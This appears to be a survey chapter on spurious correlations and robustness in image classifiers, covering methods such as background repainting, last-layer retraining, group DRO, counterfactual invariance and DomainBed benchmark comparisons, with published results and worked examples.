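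The researchers instead prepared a fixed collection of 4.6 million captioned pictures. These show 24,495 virtual objects, each rendered from 100 random positions in the upper hemisphere, and real objects taken from video frames. A vision-language model wrote the captions, but it sometimes described the same object differently from another angle, for example as a bed and then as a couch, so the researchers included the correct category in the model's instructions.

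The training aims to match each picture to its caption, as in CLIP's original training, and to bring together the features of different views of the same object. Before each pass through the data, the method calculates a central set of features for every object and finds the five views farthest from it. Training then pulls those five towards the centre. Most of the model stays frozen to preserve what it has already learned.

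The table shows the accuracy of three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, before and after this training. ViT-L/14 is the largest of the three. The viewpoint column is an average over four tests.

| Test | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual viewpoints | 42.8% → 52.4% | 46.4% → 56.6% | 53.4% → 62.3% |
| ImageNet | 66.5% → 67.8% | 70.1% → 71.9% | 75.2% → 77.3% |
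| Art and cartoons | 61.0% → 50.3% | 64.9% → 57.0% | 74.5% → 71.3% |
| Sketches | 53.6% → 45.8% | 56.0% → 50.5% | 63.2% → 61.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 75.8% → 65.0% | 77.0% → 69.0% | 83.7% → 79.2% |

Ruan and colleagues report only small average losses on tests without viewpoint changes, but the two smaller models had large drops. The gain on ImageNet is unsurprising because the training set included ImageNet's training pictures. The largest viewpoint gains came on a test of rendered objects. The training set contains renderings from a collection introduced in the same earlier paper as that test, so familiarity with the rendering style may have helped. The benefit was much smaller for the strongest starting model, a version of MetaCLIP, which improved from 62.7% to 64.5%.

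For the largest OpenCLIP model, matching the new pictures to captions improved accuracy on unusual viewpoints by only 2.6 points. Adding a trainable module raised the gain to 4.1 points, and pulling the views together raised it to 8.9. Most of the improvement thus came from how the training used the pictures. Choosing the most distant views mattered less. On the smallest model, random views gave 51.9% and the full method gave 52.6%.

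### Repainting everything except the object

Newer image editors can replace the background of a real photograph, which avoids having to generate the object. In July 2026, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, combined this with the idea of requiring similar features for the same object:

1. One model finds the object and another traces its outline.
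2. FLUX.1-Fill, an image generator, repaints everything outside the outline four times, following written descriptions such as a calm ocean or a forest floor. The software then pastes the original object back in.
3. A ResNet-50 learns to give similar features to two versions of the same picture and different features to other pictures.
4. The network learns the labels, first with equal weight on every group and then with more weight on the groups where its error is highest. The second stage is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues introduced with Waterbirds.

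They tested it on Waterbirds, MetaShift and NICO++. In their version of MetaShift, the training pictures show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and the test pictures show both on or near shelves. They used only the foxes and wolves from NICO++, training on four kinds of scenery and testing on autumn scenes and dim light. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
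|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Retraining only the last layer on balanced data | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Repainting method | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The new repainting method greatly outperformed ordinary training on every dataset, but it clearly beat last-layer retraining, which needs no generated images, only on MetaShift. The two methods differed by 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 0.1 points on NICO++, where results had a standard deviation of nearly 4 points between runs. The repainting method also uses group labels in training, while last-layer retraining needs them only for its balanced validation data.

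When Yadav and colleagues left out the step that compares versions of the same object, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 89.6%. Group DRO reached 91.6% on the original pictures, so the repainted pictures do not seem to have helped by themselves. Using the same learning rate for all layers in the final stage lowered accuracy even more, to 85.8%. A large part of the result therefore depends on careful fine-tuning.

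### What the edits miss and what they damage

All these methods need someone to decide what should vary. The descriptions for Waterbirds specify two water scenes and two land scenes, the same distinction that misleads ordinary models on this dataset. A developer who did not suspect that models were relying on the background would have no reason to write these descriptions. Steering a generator requires less prior knowledge, but it can only produce variation that the generator learned from its training images.

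Repainting cannot remove a misleading feature on the object itself. The yellow ear tag in the earlier example would appear in every repainted version, and training a model to represent these versions similarly may even strengthen its reliance on the tag. Grouping real photographs of the same object, as in the experiment with glasses, requires less knowledge of what is misleading, but it would not help either if the cow always wears its tag.

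Edits can also damage the object. Mao and colleagues chose their steering range by looking at pictures from some of the classes, so a shift that looks harmless for a ladle could distort objects in a class they did not check. Yadav and colleagues discard a repainted picture if their detector no longer finds the object. This removes the worst failures, but a bird with a damaged beak could still pass. They also drop original photographs in which the detector finds no object, which may remove the small or camouflaged animals that are most useful for training a robust classifier. They acknowledge that their results depend on the quality and variety of the generated pictures.

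Blurred edges or mismatched lighting can show that a picture was edited. Such traces do little harm if they are equally common in every class, but otherwise they become a new spurious feature. The MetaShift training set grew from 611 to 2,459 cat pictures and from 512 to 1,544 dog pictures. If all the originals stayed in, about 75% of the cat pictures and 67% of the dog pictures are edited, so a trace of editing would be weak evidence for "cat". The test pictures are unedited, so relying on such traces would not help a network classify them.

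## Should a model ignore the background or learn when to use it?

A model that calls a duck on grass a landbird may still have learned what ducks look like. If so, it may be enough to change how much that information counts in the final answer, without altering the training pictures or designing a new objective.

### Ordinary training learns the bird too

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on versions of Waterbirds that varied the share of training birds on a matching background. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version in the ordinary way, then measured worst-group accuracy on birds with scenery and on birds against plain grey.

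| Training birds on the matching background | Test birds with scenery | Test birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds did well when the background was removed. These networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may have had useful bird features before they were trained on Waterbirds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in networks trained from scratch on pictures with an easy digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, the networks' internal features still contained nearly all the information about the harder image. The main exception was when the digit always matched the label and the bottom image was much harder, a photograph of a car or truck.

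The last layer of such a network gives each feature a weight and adds up the results for each class. *Last-layer retraining* changes only those weights:

1. Train the whole network on all the training data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Assemble a small set of pictures in which every combination of label and background is equally common.
4. Fit a new last layer to that set, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

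On the standard Waterbirds dataset, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by the mix of groups in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background no longer helped the model classify the many birds shown against their usual habitat.

### What each method needs to know about groups

Group DRO trains the whole network instead. It minimises the average error of whichever group has the highest error:

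minimise, over models, the maximum over groups of (average error in that group).

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. When a group's error is high, its weight grows, so the next updates to the network count that group more heavily.

This objective fails if the network can memorise its training data, because once the error on every training picture is close to zero, the worst group's error is too, and there is nothing left to minimise. With standard settings on CelebA's blond-hair task, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. A strong penalty on large weights raised group DRO's accuracy to 86.7% but lowered ordinary training's to 37.8%. Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to the error of a group with n examples, where C is a constant the developer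 chooses. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

The table gives the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, which uses the published group DRO results.

| Method | Pictures that need group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% |
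| Last-layer retraining | Validation set only | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% |

The two robust methods are about equally accurate, but last-layer retraining needs far fewer labels and much less computation. However, it fits weights to the validation pictures, which group DRO uses only to choose settings. The size of the improvement also depends on the ordinary baseline, which varies between papers. Sagawa and colleagues reported 63.7% for their baseline on Waterbirds after tuning.

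Some researchers had reported gains from last-layer retraining even when the retraining data was as unbalanced as the original training data. To find the cause, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, 2025) varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for each stage of training. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original data, and it did worse when the retraining data was less balanced. The gain therefore comes mainly from the balance of the data and not from training in two stages.

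Hill and colleagues give the same explanation for why some variants work without labelling every group. One variant, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out picture a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the first model assigned to the correct answer. With γ = 4, a picture with p = 0.10 counts about 30 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Pictures with low p often show mismatched birds, so the weighting balances the groups indirectly.

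### Is this causal learning?

The second stage of last-layer retraining is ordinary correlational learning. It uses whatever predicts the label in the balanced set, and balancing breaks the link between background and label, as randomly assigning backgrounds would. The causal knowledge is in the choice to balance by background rather than by something else. Ordinary training on unbalanced data can learn the causal features but rely on them too little.

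Last-layer retraining can only reweight features the network already has. It would not help the model recognize a cow from overhead if no feature connects that outline with cows, and balancing the data by background does not correct for other misleading features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

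*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, November 2026) suggests how often the background contains useful information. Bersch, Tran and Roig pasted ImageNet objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked the pairings by how much the object's class differed from the class of the background's original picture. They based this ranking on the last-layer weights of ten classifiers. The accuracy of 35 models fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the most similar pairings to the least similar.

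Bersch and colleagues then examined a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as small patches and combines the results into one summary. In some of its errors, many patches indicated the correct object but the final answer was wrong. Using the patches to reorder the model's answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though the researchers measured this on the same pictures they used to design the correction. Most of the fall in accuracy came from other errors, in which few patches indicated the correct object, and changing how the network combines its evidence cannot correct those.

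### When the background is evidence

Removing the background takes away helpful information as well as misleading information. The review *Context in object detection* (2025) notes that people use the surroundings to work out what a partly hidden object is, and models benefit from them too. When Bersch and colleagues showed models objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds, accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. Six representative models also named the missing object's exact class, out of ImageNet's 1,000, in 13.3% of pictures that showed only the background.

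Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, tested models both where backgrounds mislead and where they help. They made two datasets by pasting ten kinds of object onto ten background colours in one and ten kinds of scene in the other. Each kind of object was matched with one background, and most objects in the training images appeared on their matching background. The first test paired objects and backgrounds at random. In the second, the background always matched, but blur, fog, snow or other distortions made the object hard to recognise.

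They trained 170 networks on each of the colour and scene datasets, using ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation, group DRO and several other methods. Networks that did better on random backgrounds usually did worse on distorted objects, with correlations of −0.94 in the colour dataset and −0.88 in the scene dataset. All five established methods for learning causal features improved accuracy on random backgrounds. On distorted objects, all five did worse than ordinary training in the colour dataset, and four did worse in the scene dataset.

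Part of this conflict comes from the design of the second test. Because the background always matches the object, a model could ignore the object and get every answer right. In the colour dataset, a model with ordinary training scored 95.2% on distorted objects but only 87.2% on clear objects from the training conditions, where the background sometimes did not match the object. A high score on distorted objects therefore does not show that a model uses the background only when it needs to. The background is less reliable in ordinary photographs, so the conflict may be weaker there.

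Ying and colleagues looked for properties of the networks that did well on average across the two tests, and found two:

- **Separate representation.** Information about the object and information about the background lie in different directions of the network's feature space, so that changing one barely affects the other.
- **Suitable weighting.** The object has a strong influence on the answer and the background a weak one. To measure this, the researchers swapped objects between pictures, then swapped backgrounds, and compared how much the output changed.

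As the weight shifted towards the object, average accuracy on the two tests rose and then fell. In-distribution accuracy and the training method together explained 51% of the variation in that average for colours and 70% for scenes. Adding the measures of separation and weighting raised these shares to 96% and 87%.

Experiments that altered the networks directly gave less clear results. Making the two representations overlap lowered accuracy on random scenes by 18% and raised it on distorted objects by 6%. Changing the weights also moved the two scores in opposite directions, each by less than one percentage point. These experiments show that both properties affect the trade-off between the two tests, but not that increasing either improves both scores.

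Finally, they trained networks on two kinds of extra pictures. Some show the object on a random background and the network must identify the object, which encourages it to rely on the object. Others have the object blacked out and the network must identify the background, which keeps it from discarding background information.

| Training method | Colours: random | Colours: distorted object | Scenes: random | Scenes: distorted object |
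|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.1% | 95.2% | 35.4% | 71.9% |
| Fish (best established method) | 41.1% | 92.7% | 36.9% | 71.3% |
| Both kinds of extra picture | 43.0% | 92.0% | 36.8% | 73.9% |

Compared with ordinary training, the extra pictures improved both scores on scenes, but on colours they improved the first and lowered the second, much as Fish did. The method also needs object outlines and background labels.

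Models that answer questions about pictures appear to weigh the two kinds of evidence in a similar way, and to make mistakes when the context is strong and the object is hard to see. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked four such models, including GPT-5, whether particular objects were in a picture. On 50 ordinary questions, the models' F1 scores were 96 to 100 out of 100. F1 penalises both missing an object and reporting one that is absent. The scores fell to between 58 and 61 when the questions about the same pictures concerned present objects that did not fit the scene, or absent objects that did, such as a sheep when the picture showed a cow in a field. Misleading context probably explains much of the fall, but the unexpected objects may also have been smaller or harder to see than the original ones. On a larger set of 2,000 such questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6.

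### When is ignoring the background the best policy?

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a precise meaning to ignoring a factor. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the background, and let X(z) be the picture that would have resulted if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

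f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For Waterbirds, the model would have to give the same bird the same score on land and on water. This requirement applies to individual pictures, so it is stricter than requiring a stable relationship across environments.

Nobody can photograph the same moment with two different backgrounds, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that are testable in ordinary data that records Z. If the label causes the input, an invariant model's scores must be independent of Z *within each label*. Among waterbirds, for example, the scores should have the same distribution against land and water backgrounds. If the input causes the label and a hidden factor links the label to Z, the scores must be independent of Z overall. Training can add a penalty for violating the relevant condition.

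A penalty that enforces the wrong condition can do harm. In the Waterbirds training set, most birds on water are waterbirds, so even a perfect classifier gives higher waterbird scores overall to pictures with water. Requiring equal overall scores on land and water would penalize that classifier for its correct predictions.

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on text. In one experiment, they added meaningless endings to the words "the" and "and" in product reviews, and linked the endings to the rating. After training with the matching penalty, swapping the endings changed 1.4% of the model's answers. The lowest figure with the other penalty was 2.8%, and achieving invariance that way also reduced accuracy more. In an experiment with real reviews, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in wording than no penalty did.

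Even if these penalties succeed, the model may lose useful information. In the paper's example, the label Y, a factor Z, and the input X are each "yes" or "no", and X is "yes" only if Y and Z both are. Suppose Y is whether an animal is in front of a camera at night, Z is whether the flash fires, and X is whether the picture shows an animal. An animal is there half the time.

The flash can change the picture without changing whether an animal is there, so an invariant predictor cannot use the picture at all and can do no better than always giving a 50% probability of an animal. Another rule gives a probability of 100% when the picture shows an animal and 50% otherwise. It does as well as the constant rule when the picture is dark and better when an animal is visible. It is therefore never worse, no matter how the link between flashes and animals changes, and it is better wherever the flash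 sometimes reveals an animal.

Some features of X mix information about Y with the effect of Z, and the definition discards them entirely. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor still has the lowest worst-case error if two main conditions hold. First, the mixed features must add no information about Y once one knows Z and the features that Z does not affect. Second, every value of Z must occur with more than one label. The result covers environments with the same causal graph and label frequencies, and it needs further assumptions if the input causes the label. A pasted background comes fairly close to meeting the first condition because it leaves the bird's pixels unchanged, but darkness, fog and viewpoint do not, because they change how the object itself looks.

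Practical methods can also discard stable features. *DivIL* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with artificial data, IRMv1 and the variance penalty from risk extrapolation learned some stable features much more weakly than others.

### Relearning the background in each new place

A model could keep the background features but relearn what they predict in each new environment. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that information specific to one environment can lower the error in another. But images from a new environment usually come without labels, which makes relearning difficult.

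Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, use the stable features to supply provisional labels. Their method, stable feature boosting, works as follows:

1. In the training environments, learn a predictor from stable features, using a method such as invariant risk minimisation, and separately extract the unstable features.
2. In the new environment, use the stable predictor to give every picture a provisional label.
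3. Train a second predictor to guess the provisional labels from the unstable features alone.
4. Correct the second predictor for the errors in the provisional labels.
5. Combine the two predictors.

The fourth step works because the errors follow a known pattern. Let a₀ and a₁ be the shares of "no" and "yes" cases that the provisional labels get right, which the method estimates from the stable predictor's own probabilities. If s is the probability of a provisional "yes" given the unstable features, the probability of a true "yes" is

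(s + a₀ − 1) / (a₀ + a₁ − 1).

Suppose the shape of a coloured digit indicates the correct label 75% of the time, but the colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the new environment. For simplicity, the prediction from shape serves here as the provisional label, although the published method uses probabilities. Among digits whose colour indicates "yes", 10% are truly "yes", and the provisional label is "yes" for 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%. The algorithm has access only to the 30%, but the formula recovers the true rate, (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 10%. This shows that the colour now usually indicates the wrong label, and the calculation needs no true labels from the new environment.

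The method combines the predictors by multiplying their odds and dividing by the overall odds of "yes", which are even in this example. When shape and colour both point to "yes", the odds of "yes" are 3 to 1 based on shape and 1 to 9 based on colour. The product is 1 to 3, so the answer is "no". The combined rule is right 90% of the time, although the shape predictions used to train it are right only 75% of the time.

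On Colored MNIST, the full method reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for invariant risk minimisation and 89.9% for a network trained on labelled pictures from the test environment. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using the unstable features raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points over the stable predictor alone. On medical images, the method did about as well as ordinary training once the researchers had tuned both properly.

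The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- **Stability.** The stable features must have the same relationship with the label in the new environment. The method inherits any failure to find such features in the first step.
- **Some information.** The stable features must predict the label better than chance there. If they are weak, the method still works in principle but needs more unlabelled pictures.
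- **No shared information beyond the label.** Within one environment and one label, the stable and unstable features must be independent. Fog over a marsh could break this assumption by changing the scenery and blurring the bird's outline together. Multiplying the odds would then count the same evidence twice.
- **Calibration.** When the stable predictor gives a probability of 75%, it must be right 75% of the time. Eastwood and colleagues adjust its probabilities after training, and consider the need for a stable and calibrated predictor perhaps the greatest obstacle to using the method in practice.

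The third assumption may be stricter than necessary. On an artificial dataset that violated it, the method still scored 88.6%, against 69.6% for invariant risk minimisation.

Stable feature boosting also needs enough pictures from one place to learn how the background relates to the label there. A fixed wildlife camera can supply them, but a phone app that receives single pictures from many places cannot. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, address the case where unlabelled pictures are few. They fit separate last layers to several subsets of the labelled data, then train a classifier to do well under the least favourable mixture of those layers' predictions, while allowing for small changes in the new pictures' features. They report substantial gains over earlier methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored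 MNIST. Their training covers a range of possible links between background and label, whereas stable feature boosting estimates the actual one.

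## Do causal methods beat ordinary training on realistic image tests?

Most of the gains reported so far came from datasets with a misleading feature that someone had planted or already knew about. A developer with wildlife pictures from several sites has a harder problem, because the next site may differ in many ways that nobody has listed. In *domain generalisation*, researchers study this problem by training an algorithm on data from several environments and testing it on a new one. By 2020, they had published more than thirty methods, but the scores were hard to compare because they had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings.

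### Nine algorithms under the same conditions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran nine algorithms under identical conditions in a testbed called DomainBed. It contains seven datasets:

- Colored MNIST, and Rotated MNIST, which shows digits turned by 0 to 75 degrees
- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, which show the same kinds of object in different styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches
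- VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs
- Terra Incognita, which has wildlife pictures from four camera sites

For each dataset, the researchers hid one environment, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one, then repeated this for every environment. They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and seven other methods. Some of these, such as CORAL and MMD, push a network's features towards the same distribution in every environment. The researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm in each test. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

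With settings chosen using data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy across the seven datasets and IRM averaged 66.0%. The best method, CORAL, reached 67.2%. More than three quarters of the gap between IRM and ordinary training came from DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ordinary training scored 41.2%.

In the 2021 version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ordinary training also slightly beat the best published results across the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison, averaging 81.9% against 81.6%. It lost on PACS, where a newer competitor scored 87.8% against 85.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ordinary training did well mainly because they used a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning.

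Ordinary training matched the alternatives but still wasn't robust. On Terra Incognita, it scored 47.2% at new camera sites, compared with 47.9% for IRM and 49.3% for the best method, so every method was wrong about half the time. On Rotated MNIST, ordinary training scored about 99% when the hidden angle lay between the training angles, but 95.6% and 96.7% at the two ends of the range, where it had to extrapolate.

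Group DRO averaged only 65.5%, although it does well on Waterbirds. In DomainBed, its groups are whole environments rather than combinations of label and background.

### Why the choice of validation data matters

Every algorithm has settings that someone must choose, such as the strength of IRM's penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing them:

- **Training environments.** Hold back a fifth of the pictures from each training environment and pick the network that is most accurate on them.
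- **Leave one environment out.** Train without one of the training environments, measure accuracy on it, and repeat for each. Then retrain on all of them with the settings that had the highest average.
- **Test environment.** Pick the network that is most accurate on labelled pictures from the hidden environment. A real user would not have these, so the researchers do not count this as a valid way to compare methods.

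| Data used to choose settings | Colored MNIST: ordinary | Colored MNIST: IRM | All seven: ordinary | All seven: IRM | All seven: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Leave one environment out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

IRM has a clear advantage on Colored MNIST only when researchers choose its settings with test data. Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in the two original training environments, so validation on those environments selects a network that uses colour, even if one of the 20 candidates has learned to ignore it. Holding out one of the two for validation does not help, because colour predicts the label there too.

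Colored MNIST is also the reason IRM's overall average in the last row is higher than ordinary training's. Without that dataset, IRM would average 69.0% and ordinary training 70.7%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. Any such choice relies on an assumption about how the new environment will resemble the old ones, and that assumption cannot be tested with the training data.

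### Does any method handle both kinds of shift?

DomainBed's overall average combines different kinds of problem. In six of its datasets, the environment changes how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to their labels. Only Colored MNIST reverses a link that the model could have learned.

Ye and colleagues therefore tested ordinary training and 15 specialised algorithms separately on diversity shift and correlation shift. To estimate how much of each shift a dataset contains, they trained a network to distinguish training examples from test examples and calculated both amounts from the features it learned.

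An algorithm gained a point for each dataset on which its accuracy was above the margin of error around ordinary training's accuracy, and lost a point for each on which it was below. The table shows these scores for some of the algorithms, and their accuracy on the three datasets dominated by correlation shift. During training, RSC suppresses the features a network relies on most.

| Method | Score, diversity shift | Score, correlation shift | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
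|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| IRM | −1 | 0 | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| Risk extrapolation | −1 | +1 | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| Group DRO | −1 | +1 | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| MMD | +2 | −1 | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
| RSC | +2 | −1 | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% |

No algorithm had a positive score on both kinds of shift. Only risk extrapolation and group DRO had a positive score on correlation shift, in both cases only because of their results on Colored MNIST. On the photographs in CelebA and NICO, no method beat ordinary training by a large margin.

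The scores exaggerate small differences. On PACS, ordinary training's margin of error rounded to zero, so an algorithm with 81.6% accuracy earned a point for beating ordinary training's 81.5%. The accuracies are more informative, and they differ little between most methods. Ye and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can do well under both kinds of shift.

One possible reason for these results is a shortage of training environments. Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove a hardness result about how many training environments an algorithm needs for low error in a new one. PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita have four environments each, which leaves three for training. Rosenfeld and colleagues' guarantee for linear IRM requires more environments than unstable features, and three is few by that standard.

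The type of change also matters. Zhou and colleagues count Waterbirds and CelebA, along with Colored MNIST, among the datasets whose shifts suit specialised methods. They consider the subtler shifts in DomainBed less suitable.

### What changed with large pretrained networks

Newer methods start from networks pretrained on huge collections of web data, and they score much higher on these benchmarks. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked whether the methods had improved or only started from better networks. They split the DomainBed test data by how well it aligned with what the network had learned in pretraining. Recent methods excelled on the well-aligned data, but every method they evaluated struggled on the rest, so much of the progress seems to come from pretraining.

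Pretraining on web data also changes what the benchmarks measure. Sketches are unfamiliar to a network trained only on photographs, but web training data probably includes many of them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* describes this as a risk of contamination and addresses it by training CLIP on web pictures that exclude the test styles.

### Accuracy on the line

Developers might only need to improve ordinary accuracy if better general-purpose networks also do better in new environments without any causal method. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide evidence that they do. The researchers tested many models and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. The points lay close to a rising line.

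This correlation appeared in variants of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It also appeared in satellite images, wildlife-camera pictures and an artificial test of object pose, so it covers changes in both background and viewpoint. It held across network designs, settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificial distortions and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

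The line is straight on a *probit* scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2, so an improvement from 84% to 98% counts about as much as one from 50% to 84%.

Some researchers infer that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. A model that relies more on such a correlation should be more accurate on familiar data and less accurate on shifted data. If models differed mainly in how much they relied on these correlations, the line relating the two accuracies would slope downward.

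But the line can rise even if every model depends on the background. If one model's accuracy falls from 80% on familiar data to 50% on shifted data, and another's falls from 90% to 60%, the line through them rises although both lose 30 points. The line is useful for choosing between existing models, because the model that is better on familiar data is usually also better on shifted data. It does not show how much accuracy a model would gain by ignoring the background.

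### Tests in which the misleading feature still helps

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks never shift the spurious correlation enough to harm a model that uses it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of these show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can miss untreated patients. If most patients with a collapsed lung in the test data also have tubes, the benchmark will not reveal this problem.

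Let f_stable be the best predictor that uses only stable features, and f_all the predictor that makes the best use of all features in the training data. A benchmark can test robustness to spurious correlations if

accuracy of f_stable in the new environment > accuracy of f_all in the new environment.

A benchmark is *misspecified* for comparing causal methods with ordinary training unless using the unstable features lowers test accuracy. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, for a benchmark to be suitable, the non-causal correlations must reverse in the new environment, or their signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

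A small invented example shows how weak. Suppose the label Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

- stable feature = Y + noise
- unstable feature = c × Y + noise

All the noise is independent and normal with variance 1, and c is 1 in training. The best training rule adds the two features and answers according to the sign of the sum. Its accuracy in a new environment is Φ((1 + c)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, while the stable feature alone gives Φ(1), or 84%. The benchmark is suitable only if

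(1 + c)/√2 < 1, which means c < √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

The two-feature rule scores 92% when the test keeps the link at full strength, 86% at half strength, 76% if the link vanishes and 50% if it reverses. It still beats the stable rule at half strength, so a benchmark that only halves the link would rank the model that uses the unstable feature higher.

Salaudeen and colleagues show that accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark meets their conditions, so a strong rising line suggests that the benchmark is unsuitable. Most of the leading datasets they examined show such a line. Colored MNIST meets the conditions because its link between colour and label is designed to reverse. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations in real data.

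Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, later measured the correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy using hundreds or thousands of models per dataset. It was 0.81 for PACS and 0.89 for Terra Incognita, so both fail by this criterion. It was 0.98 for CivilComments, a collection of online comments. For Camelyon17, it was 0.99 with one hospital as the test environment and 0.80 with another. Miller and colleagues had listed Camelyon17 among the weaker cases, so the result can depend on the models and the choice of test environment.

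A missing line does not prove that a dataset is suitable. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features can also make the correlation negative.

Whether a benchmark is "misspecified" depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants the most accurate model for the next camera site should use the background if it will still help there, and a benchmark with similar sites can measure whether it does. But that benchmark can't establish whether a method has removed the model's dependence on background, or how well the model will do when the background misleads. A high score for ordinary training on DomainBed is therefore good evidence that it handles mild shifts, but weak evidence that it handles severe ones.

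### Subsets where better models do worse

A benchmark can also contain pictures on which relying on a misleading feature hurts predictions, but too few to reverse the overall trend. The invented numbers below show results for three models on a test set of 800 ordinary pictures and 200 unusual ones.

| Accuracy on familiar data | 800 ordinary pictures | 200 unusual pictures | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
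| 70% | 60% | 50% | 58% |
| 80% | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 90% | 80% | 30% | 70% |

The average rises with accuracy on familiar data, although accuracy on the unusual pictures falls.

Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect to find such subsets when nobody has labelled the unusual pictures. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. The algorithm gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

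correlation between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples + λ × (target size − sum of the weights)².

The second term keeps the subset close to a chosen size. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

| Test data | Full test set | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
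| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
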